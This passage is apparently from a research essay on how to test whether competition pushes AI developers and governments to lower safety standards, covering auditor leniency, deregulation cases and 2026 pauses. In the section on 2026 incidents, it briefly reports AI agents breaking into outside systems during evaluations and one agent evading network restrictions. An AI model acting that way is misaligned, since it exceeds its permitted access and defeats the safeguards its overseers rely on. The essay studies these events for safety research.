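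Choi and colleagues compare what competing firms do with what they would do to maximize their joint profit. If going first is valuable and the systems are very similar, both firms may release early even though they would jointly prefer to wait. If their own tests are poor, each may hold back and hope the other goes first. As the chance of an unsafe system rises, competition first leads to haste, then to delay, and finally makes no difference, because neither firm would release early even without it.

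Averaging across all releases can hide both effects. If rivals' launches brought ten low-risk releases forward by 20 days and pushed ten high-risk releases back by 20 days, the average change would be zero. Researchers should therefore separate releases by risk before they look at the dates. In the model, a delay that lowers the firms' profits may also benefit everyone else, because the firms pay for only part of the harm an accident causes.

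### Competing auditors

Competition among the people who check standards can also lower them. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Facilities with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed. Car owners wanted a pass and could easily go elsewhere, while the pollution from lenient testing harmed the public.

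AI auditors could face more pressure to be lenient than emissions testers do, because they may have only a handful of customers rather than many. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who get all their revenue from it and similar companies. Since April 2026, a trust that helps oversee the company has also had to approve its choice of reviewer, but Anthropic still makes the selection. To test for leniency, researchers could compare reports by auditors whom developers chose with reports by auditors assigned at random, as the experiment in Gujarat did. They could also check whether an auditor's findings become milder when a competing auditor enters the market.

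### Governments and dated cases

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) collects cases in which governments turned away from regulating AI risks. Several look like deregulation under competitive pressure, but the dates rarely show one government following another's cut.

France is the clearest example. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them, arguing that European companies needed room to compete in a global race. In between, the French developer Mistral had raised €105 million, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, had warned that the Act could kill the company. This is good evidence for link 3, since France was thinking about foreign rivals. But France was attempting regulatory chill rather than matching a cut, because the United States had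 no comparable law to weaken. The attempt largely failed, since the final Act covers general-purpose models.

Other cases came after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute after the Paris summit and said it would no longer work on bias. The United States renamed its own institute some months later, so Britain can't have been copying that change, and renaming an institute doesn't in itself weaken any rule. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in the first half of 2025, but France had been questioning the proposal well before Trump's election.

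The Trump administration also lobbied against the AI Act and planned tariffs in response to foreign measures that it considered unfair to American technology companies. Such pressure is another possible cause of a positive slope, besides learning and yardstick competition. If the EU delays a rule to avoid a tariff, American and European standards may fall together even though the EU isn't afraid of losing AI companies. Researchers could distinguish pressure from competition for firms by comparing which governments respond most. Pressure should have the greatest effect on governments whose countries export a lot to the United States, while competition for firms should have the greatest effect on governments with AI companies that could easily leave.

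Some governments tightened their rules instead. California, Texas and Utah passed new AI laws during the same period, and Illinois later adopted the same revenue threshold as California, which looks like one state copying another's stricter standard. So far the government cases support link 3 much better than link 4.

### The incidents of 2026

Developers also tightened their safeguards at about the same time in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Later that month, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. On August 18, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening its safeguards because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach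 the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had paused part of its training for two weeks. On August 31, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training. OpenAI paused more work in September after an agent evaded network restrictions.

A common shock, in which similar accidents changed both companies' views of the risk, is a better explanation for these dates than matching. A regression on the dates could still easily suggest that the companies were matching each other. Month fixed effects would not remove all of the shock's effect, because the accidents happened at these two companies.

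One event from the same weeks is much better evidence of matching. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. ANI reported that Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Altman said what he was matching, but it was an increase in safety standards. The recent incidents may still have made both men more willing to agree. Researchers should record the pledge separately from the day an evaluator starts work.

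Such matching may happen through recruitment. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that rivals then became more interested in those practices. The blogger thezvi, who quotes this account in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

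In November, Anthropic slowed down again. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was substantial, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

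Anthropic did not use OpenAI's pause to pull ahead, as we would expect if developers only exploited each other's pauses. This could be another case of upward matching, since OpenAI's slowdown meant that Anthropic would lose less ground by slowing down too. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic had by then also filed to sell shares to the public, which gave it a further reason to avoid an accident.

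### Reactions to rivals and changed views of risk

A developer may weaken a safeguard because a rival did, or because it no longer thinks the safeguard is useful. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how hard it can be to tell which. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a second reason for the change, which is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments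 if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Kaplan's remark is direct evidence for link 3. It is weaker evidence for link 4, because Anthropic's change did not depend on a rival cutting anything. Rivals were moving quickly without having made the same promise, and Anthropic expected this could become a problem.

Anthropic also did not match its rivals on every point. At about the same time, it refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the department stopped using Claude, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic kept the limit despite losing the customer to a rival. Its app then rose to the top of Apple's download chart, so refusing may have attracted other customers.

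The reasons a company gives for lowering safeguards may not be its real ones. It can blame rivals when it wants to drop an expensive safeguard, or it may prefer to talk about risk when it is worried about rivals. Williams and colleagues note that no framework they reviewed openly gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for lowering safeguards.

Internal records are better evidence of whether one developer's cut caused another's. Suppose a rival weakens a safeguard in March and a developer does the same in April. If the developer's January draft already contained the change, the rival's cut did not cause it, although the developer might have expected that cut. OpenAI should also have records if it uses its clause, because it has promised to confirm rigorously that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Courts or regulators could demand such records, and evaluators working inside a company might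 see them.

### Which designs can work with few developers

A spatial lag is the wrong tool here. With ten developers, equal weights and a constant for each year, the arithmetic that distorted the labor-rights estimates forces the slope to be −9 whatever the developers do. Without the year constants, the common shock of summer 2026 would look like matching. With unequal weights, the slope is no longer fixed at −9, but with so few developers it could depend mostly on the weights the researcher chose.

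An event study follows developers after a rival releases a model or changes its policy. Major releases are too frequent to serve as events by themselves. If four developers each make five major releases a year, a 60-day window will contain about three on average, and researchers won't know which one a developer was responding to. Cuts to safety policies are rarer and easier to tell apart.

The asymmetry test described earlier also applies, but researchers would have to rank the developers by strictness before the event, because a developer that has made a cut will look laxer afterward.

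Both approaches need precise dates. Trackers such as ConductAtlas (2026) save successive versions of developers' policy pages, but someone still has to read the changes. For example, an entry from August 19, 2026 records that OpenAI reorganized its safety page and featured newer publications. Software that only counted changed words would register a large revision, but the tracker's summary lists no change to a safeguard.

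### A design that could count against a race

A study could track individual safeguards at every developer with a published framework. Researchers would first sort the safeguards into those that slow a release, such as testing by outsiders, and those that hardly affect its speed, such as whistleblower protection. Competition to release first should put much more pressure on the safeguards that slow a release.

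The events would be occasions when a rival weakened a safeguard, in its framework or in documented practice. Researchers would finalize the list of events before looking at anyone's response, and would separately analyze any event within 60 days of a serious incident, a new law or a summit deadline. For each event, they would classify the other developers as close or distant competitors of that rival, based on their customers and model capabilities before the event.

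The main outcome would be whether a developer weakened the same kind of safeguard within the next 120 days, as judged by coders who don't know the company or the date. A second outcome would measure what developers do in practice, such as how many days they give outside testers with a model before release. Suppose the results for the main outcome were as follows.

| Share of safeguards weakened within 120 days | Close competitors | Distant competitors |
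|---|---:|---:|
| Safeguards that slow a release | 15% | 7.5% |
| Safeguards that hardly affect speed | 5% | 5% |

The gap between the two kinds of safeguard is 10 points among close competitors and 2.5 points among distant ones, so the estimated effect of competition is 7.5 points. This comparison helps rule out two other explanations, because a general retreat from safety would have affected distant competitors too, and a loss of interest at the close competitors would have affected both kinds of safeguard. To test whether the result could be due to chance, researchers could move the events to random dates a thousand times and count how often the difference was at least 7.5 points. They would also look for an earlier draft or other record of when the developer decided on each cut.

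The study could also look for regulatory chill, where competition keeps standards from rising, because some developers publish their plans. Anthropic now maintains a public roadmap of safety goals, grades its own progress and keeps old versions online. If goals that slow a release fell behind schedule more often after a close rival cut its safety standards than at other times, competition may have prevented improvements that the company had already announced.

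Researchers will have few events to study at first. Ten events with four close competitors each give 40 cases in which a competitor could respond. If competitors weakened a safeguard in 10% of those cases, the 95% confidence interval would extend about nine percentage points either way, and subtracting the comparison group's rate would widen it further. Narrowing the first interval to five points either way would take about 35 events, so researchers would probably have to collect data for several years or settle for detecting only large effects.

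Researchers should decide in advance how large an effect would matter. If they chose five points, an interval estimate of −3 to 4 would be evidence against a race to the bottom of that size, while one of −8 to 12 would be inconclusive. If developers matched rivals' increases as readily as cuts, the study would show that they match each other but not that this lowers standards.
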